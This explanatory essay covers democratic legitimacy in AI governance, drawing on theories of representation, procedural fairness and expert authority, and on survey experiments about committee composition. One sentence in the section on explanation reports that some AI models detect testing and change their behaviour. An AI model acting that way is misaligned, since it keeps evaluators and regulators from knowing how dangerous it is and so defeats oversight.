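# Democratic Legitimacy in AI Governance: Representation, Fairness and Public Trust

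## What legitimacy is and how a government can reflect its citizens

Governments and companies both make rules for artificial intelligence. A parliament may ban the police from scanning faces in a crowd, and a company decides which questions its chatbot won't answer. AI governance means the laws, public bodies, company rules and informal pressures that shape how people build and use AI. Questions about its democratic legitimacy concern what gives someone the right to make those rules, and what reasons a person who dislikes a rule might have to accept it.

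Social media shows that people can object to a system even when it works. The algorithms that rank posts helped more people publish, at lower cost and to larger audiences than before. Yet the public began to ask why a handful of firms should decide what everyone sees, and the firms risked losing users and facing tighter regulation. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) takes this as evidence that being useful does not give a system authority. It is an imperfect test, since many critics also thought the feeds did harm. But the complaint about who decides would still apply to a harmless feed, because nobody would have chosen the people running it.

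### A right to rule and the belief in one

Legitimacy is the right to rule, or to make rules that others have reason to accept. Whether someone has that right is a moral question. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among people subject to a power that those who hold it use it rightfully. Researchers measure this belief through surveys, experiments and observations of behavior. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) likewise distinguishes a prescriptive concept of legitimacy from a descriptive one.

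Much of the literature uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that an authority is legitimate. In *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, Tyler (2006) defines it as a psychological property that leads people to think an authority proper and just. Abiri also means a belief when he writes of "recognition". A finding that some procedure raises legitimacy in this sense does not show whether the authority deserves it. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) write in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* that the belief implies only that the populace acquiesces, and that governments have often drawn on it to win support for morally dubious laws.

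Trust is distinct from legitimacy. It is the expectation, warranted or not, that an institution will act competently and in one's interest. Levi and colleagues propose that people base trust on how they view their leaders' motives, officials' competence and the government's performance, while their judgement of whether procedures are fair separately affects their willingness to obey. They tested this model on a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries and found that trustworthiness and procedural fairness were both associated with willingness to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. But trustworthiness is at best a necessary condition for belief in legitimacy, not a sufficient one, as Levi (2019) later argued. For example, a patient can trust a hospital's software to read her scan correctly and still deny that the hospital had the right to hand the decision to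 software.

Legality means that officials make and apply a rule according to the law. Legality alone can increase perceived legitimacy. Abiri cites survey work from China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which respondents saw policies, including the censorship of online speech, as more legitimate when they had legal form, even without rights guarantees or independent courts. Fair treatment had a larger effect. Few democrats would conclude that this perception gives a government the right to censor.

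Finally, popularity is whether people like the result, and legitimacy matters most when they don't. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) writes that a legitimating argument must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they conflict with one's own preferences.

### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf treats the two halves of Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people as different reasons to obey a government. Suppose a national health service lets an AI system decide the order in which patients get surgery.

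Input legitimacy comes from citizens having a say in what the government does. The waiting list would have input legitimacy if the parties had fought an election over whether software should rank patients and the winners had then legislated for it. Patients could then regard the rule as one they had collectively given themselves. Output legitimacy comes from the government solving problems that people cannot solve alone or through markets. The list would have output legitimacy if fewer patients died waiting. Scharpf adds that government for the people must not abuse minorities or serve the special interests of office holders. A list that cut deaths overall by always placing one group last would therefore lack output legitimacy.

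Each ground has a weakness that bears on AI. Majority voting gives the losers a reason to obey only if the majority takes some account of their welfare, which Scharpf thinks presupposes a strong sense of common identity. Requiring everyone's consent avoids that difficulty but risks preventing any effective decision. Decisions can also affect people in other countries who had no vote on them. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France. A company that writes rules in one country for a chatbot used in many others creates the same problem, and it has no electorate at home either.

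Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, uses "throughput" legitimacy to mean the quality of the governing process between citizens' demands and the government's results. She describes it as government with the people, and judges it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. The health service would have throughput legitimacy if it published the criteria the software uses to rank patients, consulted patients' groups about them, and made a named official answer for the system before a parliamentary committee. Publishing the criteria alone would not be enough, because Schmidt's definition of accountability also requires a forum that scrutinises what officials disclose.

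Schmidt's most useful claim is that good results can partly make up for citizens having little say, and a strong say can partly make up for mediocre results. She argues that good process does not make up for a lack of either, but bad process undermines both. If patients learn that officials quietly moved their friends up the list, neither the election nor the lower death rate will preserve legitimacy. Her argument about the European Union is theoretical, not empirical, but if it carries over, an AI company or agency has much to lose from a careless procedure and less to gain from a polished one.

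### What it means to see oneself in a government

When people say that a government does or does not "represent" them, they may mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which separated four views of the term.

Formal representation concerns how a representative gets her position and is held answerable, not how well she does the job. One part of it is authorisation, in which the people bound by decisions grant power to the decision maker, either directly or through those they elect. Engel describes a strict version in German constitutional law, where any interference with freedom or property needs a statute, and the official who carries it out must be appointed through a chain that leads back to parliament. The other part is accountability, which can mean that voters can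 punish a representative or, more mildly, that she must explain herself to them.

Descriptive representation means that decision makers resemble the people they decide for in background or experience. Citizens' assemblies take this idea furthest. Their organisers draw members by lot so that the group mirrors a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Symbolic representation depends on what a representative stands for in people's eyes, and the only test is whether they accept her. Substantive representation means that decision makers act for the interests and views of the people they decide for, whatever their own background. Theorists disagree over whether "interests" means what people say they want or what would be good for them. On the waiting list, for example, patients may want a doctor to rank them even if the software would save more of their lives.

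A citizen who sees herself reflected in a government could mean any of four things: that she helped to put it there and can help to remove it, that people like her sit in it, that it feels like hers, or that it does what people like her want or need. She can wrongly believe or wrongly doubt any of these except that it feels like hers. For example, she may not notice that a government serves her well, or she may trust a minister who shares her accent but works against her.

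An institution can also pass one of these tests and fail another. An elected parliament with no nurses, drivers or clerks passes the formal test for a law on workplace AI but fails the descriptive one. A citizens' assembly on the same law does the reverse, because the public did not elect its members and cannot vote them out. Pitkin noticed this tension between resemblance and accountability, although some later theorists regard a fair lottery as a form of authorisation in its own right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A panel of surgeons who set sensible priorities for the waiting list may represent patients only substantively. The complaint that "the public had no representation" therefore can't be checked until somebody specifies which kind was missing.

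### Fair treatment

Procedural fairness means that a decision maker acts neutrally and with respect, gives those affected a hearing, and offers reasons that they can follow. The psychologist Tom Tyler has done much of the work on why it matters. In Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, the parts are voice, neutrality, treatment with dignity, and trust that the authority cares about the people in front of it. (Trust is thus an ingredient of fairness here, while the model he built with Levi and Sacks keeps the two apart.)

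Tyler's central evidence comes from interviews that he and Yuen Huo held with 1,656 residents of Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Whether people did as the authorities told them depended about equally on the fairness of the procedure and on whether the outcome suited them, but their willingness to accept the decision depended almost entirely on the procedure. This held for both white and minority respondents. Tyler also reports a study of Australians arrested for drunk driving, which used police records instead of people's own accounts. Within two years, the police rearrested 3.3 per cent of those who had seen the law as highly legitimate and 15.6 per cent of those who had not. In the earlier *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler asked 652 people in Chicago about similar encounters. He found that seven things independently shaped whether they thought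 the authorities had acted fairly, including the chance to put their case, honesty, bias and the opportunity to correct errors.

These findings seem to contradict Schmidt, who doubts that good process can compensate for bad results. MacCoun (2005) reviewed three decades of such research and concluded that people care deeply about process even when it is slow or costly and the outcome goes against them. The most likely explanation is that they are looking at different things. Drivers stopped at the roadside seldom dispute that there should be police, so they mostly judge the officer's manner. With a new AI rule, people may be disputing the rule-maker's authority itself, and most will never meet whoever wrote the rule. Tyler's results are therefore a good reason to expect fairness to matter in AI governance, but they provide little basis for predicting how much.

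### A well-aligned system and a rightful one

Abiri applies this distinction to AI. For him, alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely under evaluation, while legitimacy concerns who was entitled to choose those objectives and whether the people living under the system accept that choice as justified. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore face a crisis of legitimacy.

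His main example of a partial remedy is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and gives reasons for its rulings. Such a board can make moderation less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta's power over so much public speech. In Schmidt's terms, the company has improved its throughput legitimacy but still lacks input legitimacy.

Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. Integration means putting the rules for AI in places that a society already treats as authoritative, such as statutes, agency rulemaking or industry codes that a regulator supervises. Familiarity means giving rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use. The practical test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the system is doing and predict outcomes well enough to act. Contestation means giving people a credible way to have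 a decision reviewed. A patient whom the software moved down the list should be able to see how to challenge the ranking, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy.

The principles rest on legal and political theory, and Abiri does not test them on an AI system. Integration looks the most fragile, because it relies on the authority of existing institutions, which would be weak where people already distrust their parliament. Abiri warns of a different danger, "legitimacy-washing", which is publication that constrains nobody or consultation that gives the public no real voice.

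### From representation to rules that last

Together these accounts suggest a causal chain in which representation affects whether people see a decision as fair, perceived fairness affects whether they accept it, and acceptance affects whether the rule lasts. Levi and colleagues describe much of this sequence when they suggest that a group with too few seats in the legislature may feel less ownership of policy and more injustice, and become less willing to obey. They offer this as theory, and their analysis of African survey data did not measure the effect of democratisation. Scharpf (2009) addresses the end of the chain in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity*, arguing that shared beliefs in legitimacy secure the consent of those who lose a decision and so spare governments much of the cost of controls and sanctions. If the chain holds, it matters for safety goals (preventing large-scale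 harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control), because a rule against such harm would stop protecting people if public opposition led to its repeal.

Better representation may not change people's perceptions of fairness, because they also consider honesty, consistency and bias, and because, as Engel points out, no individual voter can verify her influence on a decision. She has to rely on signals, which may mislead her.

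Fairness may not produce acceptance if people mainly care about the result. Engel and his colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants paid tax on their earnings and could buy influence over which organisation received the money. Participants paid more for more influence, and evaded less tax when they had it. But most also believed, correctly, that others would favour recipients they themselves would find acceptable. Engel concludes that participants wanted a say chiefly so they could send the money where they wanted. People with that attitude might abandon a fair procedure once it stopped producing the results they wanted, though behaviour in a game about donations may not carry over to laws.

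And a rule's survival may have little to do with whether people accept it. Scharpf notes that the need for legitimacy grows with the sacrifice a rule demands and shrinks where people can opt out, so a rule that demands little or is easy to avoid may last because people don't care enough to oppose it. European Union law can outlive its support because changing it takes a proposal from the Commission and broad agreement among member states. A rule that most people accept may still be undone by a change of government or a well-organised minority. Survival may also lead to acceptance, as people get used to what is already there.

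Public acceptance is not always desirable. If a company consults the public and ignores the answers, people are right to distrust it, and a campaign that won them over would raise its perceived legitimacy without making it more legitimate. Abiri therefore treats resistance as a sign that authorisation, reasons or a means of challenge may be missing, rather than as ignorance that better communication would cure. That is a sound first assumption, though people can also resist a rule because they have false beliefs about it. Similarly, calling a view "AI populism", the writer Jasmine Sun's term for seeing AI as an elite political project to be resisted, does not show whether the suspicion is justified. Measuring acceptance also cannot settle whether experts need a democratic mandate for a safety rule, because that is a moral question.

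Four questions bring the chain to bear on a real case:

1. Who was affected, including people who had no vote in the matter?
2. Who decided, on whose authorisation, and who could have overruled or removed them?
3. Could those affected see themselves in the decision, in any of Pitkin's four senses, and did they get a hearing and reasons they could follow?
4. What did they do next: comply, complain, sue, protest, vote or leave, and did the rule survive it?

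## Does a safety rule made by experts need a democratic mandate?

Suppose an agency of scientists forbids anyone in a democratic country to train an AI model capable enough to help a user do something catastrophic, such as make a pathogen that spreads from person to person. The agency holds no vote and consults nobody. No parliament gave it this power, and its members choose their own successors. Suppose too that without the rule, somebody would have trained such a model and many people would have died. Most citizens never asked for the rule, and some of them lose by it because the forbidden models might also have found new medicines.

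People usually object to experts because they make mistakes. The case assumes the experts made none, to test whether any other objection remains. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about power over other people: what it is for, how the powerful use it, and whether they have the right to use it. Here the purpose is good, but the procedure is closed and nobody authorised the rule makers. Philosophers disagree about whether a closed procedure and a lack of authorisation are wrong in themselves, or only because they tend to produce bad rules.

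A right to enforce a rule may also exist without a duty to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about democracy, that someone can think it the best form of government and still deny that citizens have a duty to obey its decisions. Perhaps the agency may use force to stop a laboratory that has no duty to obey it, as a bystander may take a drunk driver's keys.

### Judging the rule by its results

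Instrumentalists hold that a form of government is legitimate because of what it achieves. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, starts from the need to justify governments' power to compel people to obey. He accepts, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic, but he argues that it is legitimate because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. A vote is a small share of power over others, and in his view nobody has a basic right to such power.

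Arneson compares ways of governing over time, not single decisions, so one sound rule isn't enough to justify the agency. An agency that picks its own members might set a sound threshold this year and, ten years later, one that favours its friends in industry, and nobody could remove its members. Christiano (2011), in *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*, draws on empirical studies to argue that democracies normally protect certain urgent human rights, while nondemocracies and partial democracies reliably fail to. That evidence concerns forms of government, so it doesn't show how one unaccountable agency inside a democracy would behave. Still, an instrumentalist should ask whether an agency answerable to parliament would have prevented the same deaths. If so, there is little reason to prefer the self-appointed agency, though it may be the better choice if parliamentary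 oversight would have delayed the rule until after the disaster.

Joseph Raz offered a different test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his "service conception", an authority exists to help the people under it do what they already have reason to do. A developer has reason not to help cause a pandemic, whatever an agency tells her. An agency's directives should reflect reasons of that kind. The agency has authority over her if she would act on those reasons better by following it than by trusting her own judgement. She should then let its directive replace her own weighing of the risks, instead of treating it as one more thing to weigh.

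No step in this argument mentions a vote. A developer racing against rivals is under pressure to believe that her model is safe, so she would probably do better to follow the rule. But Raz's authority varies from person to person. He remarked that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, and a researcher who understands the models better than the agency might escape its authority in the same way. (She may still have reason to keep to a common limit, since stopping alone achieves little if her rivals carry on.)

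Raz also limited authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Whether a model can design a pathogen plainly meets this condition, but how much risk a society should run in exchange for new medicines may not. Someone who accepts the rest of Raz's theory could therefore deny that the agency has authority over that choice.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, by comparing voters to jurors. He argues that jurors who ignore the evidence or can't understand it wrong the defendant, because they are using force on someone in a high-stakes matter without competence. He holds voters to the same standard, and says most of them know little about what they decide because a single vote almost never changes the result, so they have little reason to study. He concludes that people should prefer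 some form of epistocracy if it would make more competent decisions than democracy.

On this view the agency needs no vote, and holding one might make things worse. But the agency has to meet Brennan's standard too, and experts who know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities may not know how to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against lost medicines. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, divides the work in this way, giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks while experts contribute within those boundaries. Brennan could reply that voters are no better at weighing risks than at reading test results.

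Donahue objects in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by the knowledgeable denies a people the chance of collective moral achievement. In the hypothetical case, citizens are safe but can't take credit for choosing restraint. That seems a loss, though a small one compared with many deaths.

### Judging the rule by who made it

Christiano also defends democracy on grounds that don't depend on its results in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally, and to do so in a way they can see. But people disagree about what equality demands, and everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests and experience. If one group imposes its view of the common good, everyone else can see only that this group's judgement counted for more than theirs. Giving everyone an equal say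 in making the shared rules is therefore the only way to treat people publicly as equals while they disagree, and anyone who overrides the result treats fellow citizens as inferiors.

The agency fails this test, even though its rule protects everyone equally, because it chose the aim as well as the means. Christiano thinks citizens should choose a society's aims and can leave experts to find the means, so he doesn't ask citizens to set technical thresholds.

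Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He argues that nobody has authority over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. What makes a view "qualified" is open to argument, but Estlund means to exclude only crazy or vicious objections. A citizen can sensibly object to any proposal to let the wise rule, because educated people may know more and still share biases that nobody has identified. Universal suffrage avoids ranking people by their wisdom. Among the procedures that all qualified views could accept, Estlund favours the one that tends to decide best, and he argues that this is democracy so long as it does better than chance.

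Virologists' expertise gives people a reason to take their advice but does not by itself oblige anyone to obey them, even if, as the agency's supporters might answer, every sensible person accepts that virologists know more about viruses. Estlund does allow for an exception in emergencies. After a plane crash, he suggests, a flight attendant who directs passengers to help the injured may have authority even over someone who refuses, because refusing is wrong. An agency that had days to prevent a catastrophe could make a similar claim, but the claim would weaken once there was time to convene parliament.

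In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin points out that a people can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first settle who may vote. States usually decide membership by territory or nationality. Goodin thinks these matter mainly because people who live together tend to affect each other's interests, so the underlying principle should be that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a say in it.

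This is the all-affected principle, and it becomes very demanding. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a say on everything. A narrower principle gives a say only to the people whom a rule coerces. It would include the developers whom the agency restrains, but not foreigners whom the rule only saves from a pandemic. On Goodin's principle, the agency fails because it asked nobody, and a national referendum would also fail because it would exclude affected foreigners.

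### Changing the case

The table gives the likely verdicts when the details change. In the last column, parliament appoints the agency but most of the people affected live in other countries.

| Theory | Self-appointed agency | Parliament appoints it | A company makes the rule | Most of those affected live abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arneson | Only if nothing feasible does better over time | Easier to defend, because voters can correct it | Harder to defend, because profit may bend the rule | No change, if foreigners' welfare counts equally |
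| Raz | Yes, for people who do better by following it | No change | Yes, but probably for fewer people | No change |
| Brennan | Yes, if competent and in good faith | No change, unless politics lowers competence | Doubtful on good faith | No change |
| Christiano | No | Yes | No | Doubtful without agreement between states |
| Estlund | No, except perhaps in an emergency | Yes | No | Doubtful for foreigners whom it coerces |
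| Goodin | No | Only if nobody outside is affected | No | No |

Parliamentary appointment matters most to Christiano and Estlund because it gives citizens an equal say in who holds the power. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, also hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that a focus on good outcomes overlooks this. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between 'Governance of AI'* (2023), they describe how an agency could meet this requirement. Citizens authorise a parliament directly by electing it. Parliament then sets the aims of AI policy, makes the coercive decisions and mandates other bodies to work out the details. These steps form a "chain of legitimacy" between the people affected and the people who decide.

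However, appointing the scientists might not be enough. Erman and Furendal let mandated bodies make only non-coercive administrative decisions, and a ban on training is coercive. On their account, parliament itself would have to enact the ban and leave the agency to decide which tests show that a model has crossed the threshold.

The United States has something like this arrangement for medical devices that use AI. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates the legitimacy of the Food and Drug Administration's rules for these devices as "adequate", citing the agency's long-standing mandate from Congress, its public advisory committees and its reliance on evidence that any qualified person can review. He rates its accountability as "strong", partly because Congress oversees the agency and the agency can recall devices. These are one analyst's ratings, but they suggest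 that an expert body can have a reasonable claim to legitimacy without a public vote on each decision.

A company needs no democratic mandate to decline to train its own models above the threshold. The difficulty arises when its rule governs other people, for instance because it owns the computing power that its rivals rent. Erman and Furendal compare the European Union's principles for "trustworthy AI" with Microsoft's for "responsible AI". The two lists are similar, and Microsoft's may have more effect, but only the EU can claim that its authority traces back to voters.

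Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that a company can strengthen values such as openness and accountability without gaining the right to decide for others. States can delegate that right to private bodies. Under the Geneva Conventions, for example, the Red Cross has a mandate to monitor how states carry out humanitarian law. But Erman and Furendal think companies whose influence comes from the market have little prospect of gaining such a right.

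The company might say that its customers agreed to its terms. Lazar answers that one person's consent affects others who never gave theirs, as when a company uses that person's data to draw inferences about someone else. Lazar also argues that consent carries little weight when refusing means giving up most of digital life.

The best reply to Erman and Furendal is that an illegitimate rule may be better than no rule. Lazar, who shares many of their premises, concedes that if companies don't govern new parts of digital life responsibly, nobody else will in the near future. Erman and Furendal's argument shows at most that the company lacks a right to govern, not that it should withdraw a rule that is saving lives.

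Their position is harder to defend when most of the people affected live abroad. They say those affected must be able to take part as equals, yet they count the EU's rules as legitimate because the chain leads back to EU citizens. They also note that the EU hopes its law will set the standard for the rest of the world, but a developer in Nairobi who follows that standard has no vote in the EU. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that who should have a say depends on why one values democracy. Christiano argues that people owe each other an equal say when their lives are bound up together to a similar degree, a condition that Goodin's principle does not impose. Because lives are seldom bound up this way across borders, Christiano would look to fair agreements between states.

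### Whether AI calls for more participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the view that the public should take part in AI policy as much as possible. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reconstruct his central argument. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. It would be justified if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into systems of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI by itself does none of these things. Courts were coercive before they used software, and the pervasive effects come from the social structures around AI.

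Himmelreich has four further objections to participation. It overlaps with existing forms of governance. It uses up resources, which leads to injustice because the most marginalised people lack the time and money to take part. It is morally short-sighted and so creates problems of its own. It is also the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would instead improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions.

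The self-appointed agency's power still needs democratic legitimation by Himmelreich's own standard, because a ban is coercive whether or not AI itself is coercive. He disputes only that legitimation requires mass participation.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, in the sense that nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. That stretches the meaning of "coerce", since people can't opt out of electricity either, and few would want a citizens' panel for every power station. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) have a better answer in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. They argue that search engines and social media feeds have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms, so those effects can't be attributed to an institution that already existed.

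Wielinga and Buijsman also give a reason for participation that holds even if it improves nothing. Following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, they say that people are dominated when others determine the conditions of their actions and they have no control in return. Giving people a voice, and taking it seriously, is then part of treating them as equals. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate its citizens, although it could still oppress groups whose views the government ignored. So on the threshold rule they are closer to Himmelreich than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides could accept an agency under parliament but would differ over whether it must also seek out the people with most to lose, such as patients waiting for a drug. To address the cost of participation, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, and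 *The urban right to AI* proposes scaling the effort to the risk.

### What the agency would have to explain

An agency with a democratic mandate can still govern without the public seeing how it makes decisions. Lazar argues that this would undo the mandate. Power over others threatens their liberty, their standing as equals and their collective control over their shared life. To counter that threat, the powerful must stay within set limits and have democratic authorisation. But citizens can't enforce limits they can't observe, or withdraw an authorisation they don't know they gave. So reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether they are being governed properly, which means that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

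Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. She cannot prove that she is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

He thinks that rule makers owe these explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the person a decision affects. In his view, they have to show which rules they applied, on what evidence, whether they treated like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom, back to the voters. They don't have to show how an AI model works inside. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of notices demanding that people repay benefits. An explanation of its decisions revealed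 that it averaged people's incomes, which the government had no right to do.

The agency would have to explain how it measures danger, why it set the threshold where it did and what benefits it gave up. Publishing every test might help someone build the weapon the agency fears. Lazar would have the agency brief elected representatives in a secure setting, as he thinks the military should. A self-appointed agency could do all this and still fail, because its explanation would show that nobody had authorised it.

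A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would prefer a mysterious treatment that works to a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar answers that patients can safely accept such a treatment because trials have measured its results, and because they have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. The threshold rule lacks the most important of these safeguards, because nobody can run a trial to count the pandemics it prevented. The hypothetical rule works only by stipulation, and citizens of a real country would have to take the agency's word that their rule works or examine the agency's reasons.

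Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the usual grounds for a right to explanation require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. This is less of a problem for Lazar, who asks mostly about procedures and people. Karlan and Kugelberg raise a stronger objection to Lazar in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that such a right is superfluous, impossible to secure or not the best way to get what people want from it, and that its defenders have no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for other areas of social and scientific policy. Independent auditors might catch more errors than a public that reads explanations. But the auditors would have to report to somebody, and citizens would need to know who appointed them, so a weaker version of Lazar's duty remains.

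A more practical difficulty is that some recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so an agency may be unable to find out, and therefore explain, how dangerous a model is. Rost points out that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this.

### When the majority is the danger

The worry so far has been that too few people decide, but Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries about appeals to democracy that let a majority impose its values on everyone else. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but most of their neighbours think it would teach a false religion, so it probably never gets built. He also imagines a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and a quarter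 don't care about. Few would say that the half who hate it may forbid it for that reason alone.

The liberal reply is to give everyone rights that no majority can vote away, and to limit what any government may decide. Many democratic theorists accept such limits. Christiano argues that a majority that takes away people's basic liberties or their vote destroys the public equality that gave its decisions authority. Lazar holds that legitimate power extends no further than its justified purpose requires. On these grounds, a legislature could ban models that might help to start a pandemic, but it would need a much stronger reason than distaste to stop people from writing poems with a chatbot. Masley himself thinks that people should have democratic control over dangerous technology, just as they should have a say in whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons.

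Rights don't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as a danger to others. A majority may claim to fear harm when it merely dislikes AI, and a company can dismiss a real danger as a matter of taste. In many countries, unelected judges settle such disputes. Defenders of the threshold agency could ask why these judges may overrule a majority to protect its members' rights, but unelected scientists may not do so to protect their lives. The usual answer is that judges hold their power under a constitution that the people can amend. This supports giving a safety agency a protected but limited place in law, but not letting scientists appoint themselves.

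### Where evidence runs out

The theories agree more in practice than their premises suggest. None requires that citizens asked for the rule, and all let experts settle technical details. All give people grounds to object if the experts are incompetent or self-serving. We can't simply assume that a real agency is right, so most of these philosophers could support one that has a limited task from parliament, publishes its reasons and can be overruled. An instrumentalist would support it because its mistakes can be corrected, and Christiano because it respects citizens' equal standing. Goodin would still want people in other countries to be heard.

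Evidence could narrow some of the remaining disagreements. Researchers can study whether voters are as ignorant as Brennan thinks, whether oversight makes agencies slower or more careful, and whether rules without public support last.

If a self-appointed agency and a mandated one always issued the same rules and saved the same lives, Arneson would have no reason to prefer either. Christiano would say that citizens under the self-appointed agency suffer an injustice. No study could settle this disagreement, because the two agencies' results are the same by assumption. Nor could a study show how many lives would outweigh the injustice, if it is one. Lazar allows that a good enough end could make unauthorised power permissible overall, though there would still be something to regret. But people who agree on all the facts may disagree about whether preventing a hundred deaths is enough or it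 takes a million.

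## Experiments on who decides and whether people accept the result

Everyday comparisons are a poor way to test whether people accept a rule more readily when its makers resemble them. Suppose that residents trust their council more in towns where more women serve on it. The women may have earned that trust, trusting residents may be more likely to elect women, or prosperity may increase both trust and the number of women elected.

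Survey experiments avoid this problem. Researchers write a short news story about a decision and vary one feature of it, such as who sat on the committee. Each respondent reads one version, chosen at random, and everyone answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in income, politics and everything else. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the feature they changed.

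However, readers may infer other things from that feature. Someone who learns that half of a committee are women may guess that it leans left, in which case the experiment measures her reaction to both the gender balance and the presumed politics.

### Committees with and without women

*All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) reports an experiment from November 2016 in which a representative sample of Americans read an invented newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing the penalties for sexual harassment at work. The committee had either eight men or four men and four women, and it either raised or lowered the penalties. Respondents then judged whether the decision was right and whether it was fair. They also judged the way the committee reached it, by saying whether the process was fair,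 whether they would go along with the result, and whether they trusted the institution.

Respondents thought better of a decision to lower the penalties if women had sat on the committee, but the committee's make-up did not affect their opinion of a decision to raise them. Both Democrats and Republicans rated the process higher when women were present, whichever way the committee decided. A separate group read about penalties for mistreating farm animals, an issue with no special bearing on women. They also rated the balanced committee's process higher, but the committee's make-up did not affect their opinion of the decision.

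Men also preferred the balanced committee, although it included fewer men, so respondents wanted more than to see people like themselves among the decision makers. They seem to have cared whether the committee excluded half the public, and especially whether it excluded the people who stood to lose.

The same researchers later measured the effect in 12 democracies, from Mexico and Peru to Norway and New Zealand. In *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2025), respondents read about a city council that required certain employees to take training on either sexual harassment or the treatment of farm animals. The council had either eight men or four men and four women. In some versions, the balanced council was elected under a rule that made parties run equal numbers of male and female candidates. The analysis covers 13,274 people.

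On the harassment story, readers rated the balanced council's decision 0.30 standard deviations higher than the same decision by eight men, and its process 0.85 higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) If the group's make-up had no effect, a randomly chosen reader of the balanced version would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of the all-male version 50 times in 100. With an effect of 0.30, that would happen about 58 times, and with an effect of 0.85, about 73 times, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. Telling readers about the candidate rule reduced the balanced council's advantage on process only slightly, to 0.74.

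The larger figure probably overstates how much people care when nobody prompts them, because one of the three questions behind it asked respondents to think "for a moment about the gender composition of the council" before they judged the process. The researchers did this to draw out explicit views. Somewhat reassuringly, *Americans have more faith in legislatures where women are equally represented* (Entman, 2018) reports that the preference for balance also appeared in the American study, where respondents only saw photographs of the committee.

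The figure is also an average of answers about fairness, trust and whether someone should overturn the decision, although the causal chain from representation to lasting rules treats these three separately. The answers tend to rise and fall together, which fits the idea that people accept what they think is fair. But the experiment varied only who decided, so it can't establish whether perceived fairness led to acceptance or whether a general liking for the council raised both.

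### When people dislike the outcome

Women had the most to lose when the committee cut the penalties for harassment, but Entman reports that having a gender-balanced committee improved men's view of that decision twice as much as women's. Clayton suggests that people with firm opinions pay less attention to who is on the panel, and 75 per cent of women called sexual harassment a very serious problem, against 55 per cent of men. The published article, *All Male Panels?* (2019), describes the evidence that the committee's effect differed between men and women as only suggestive.

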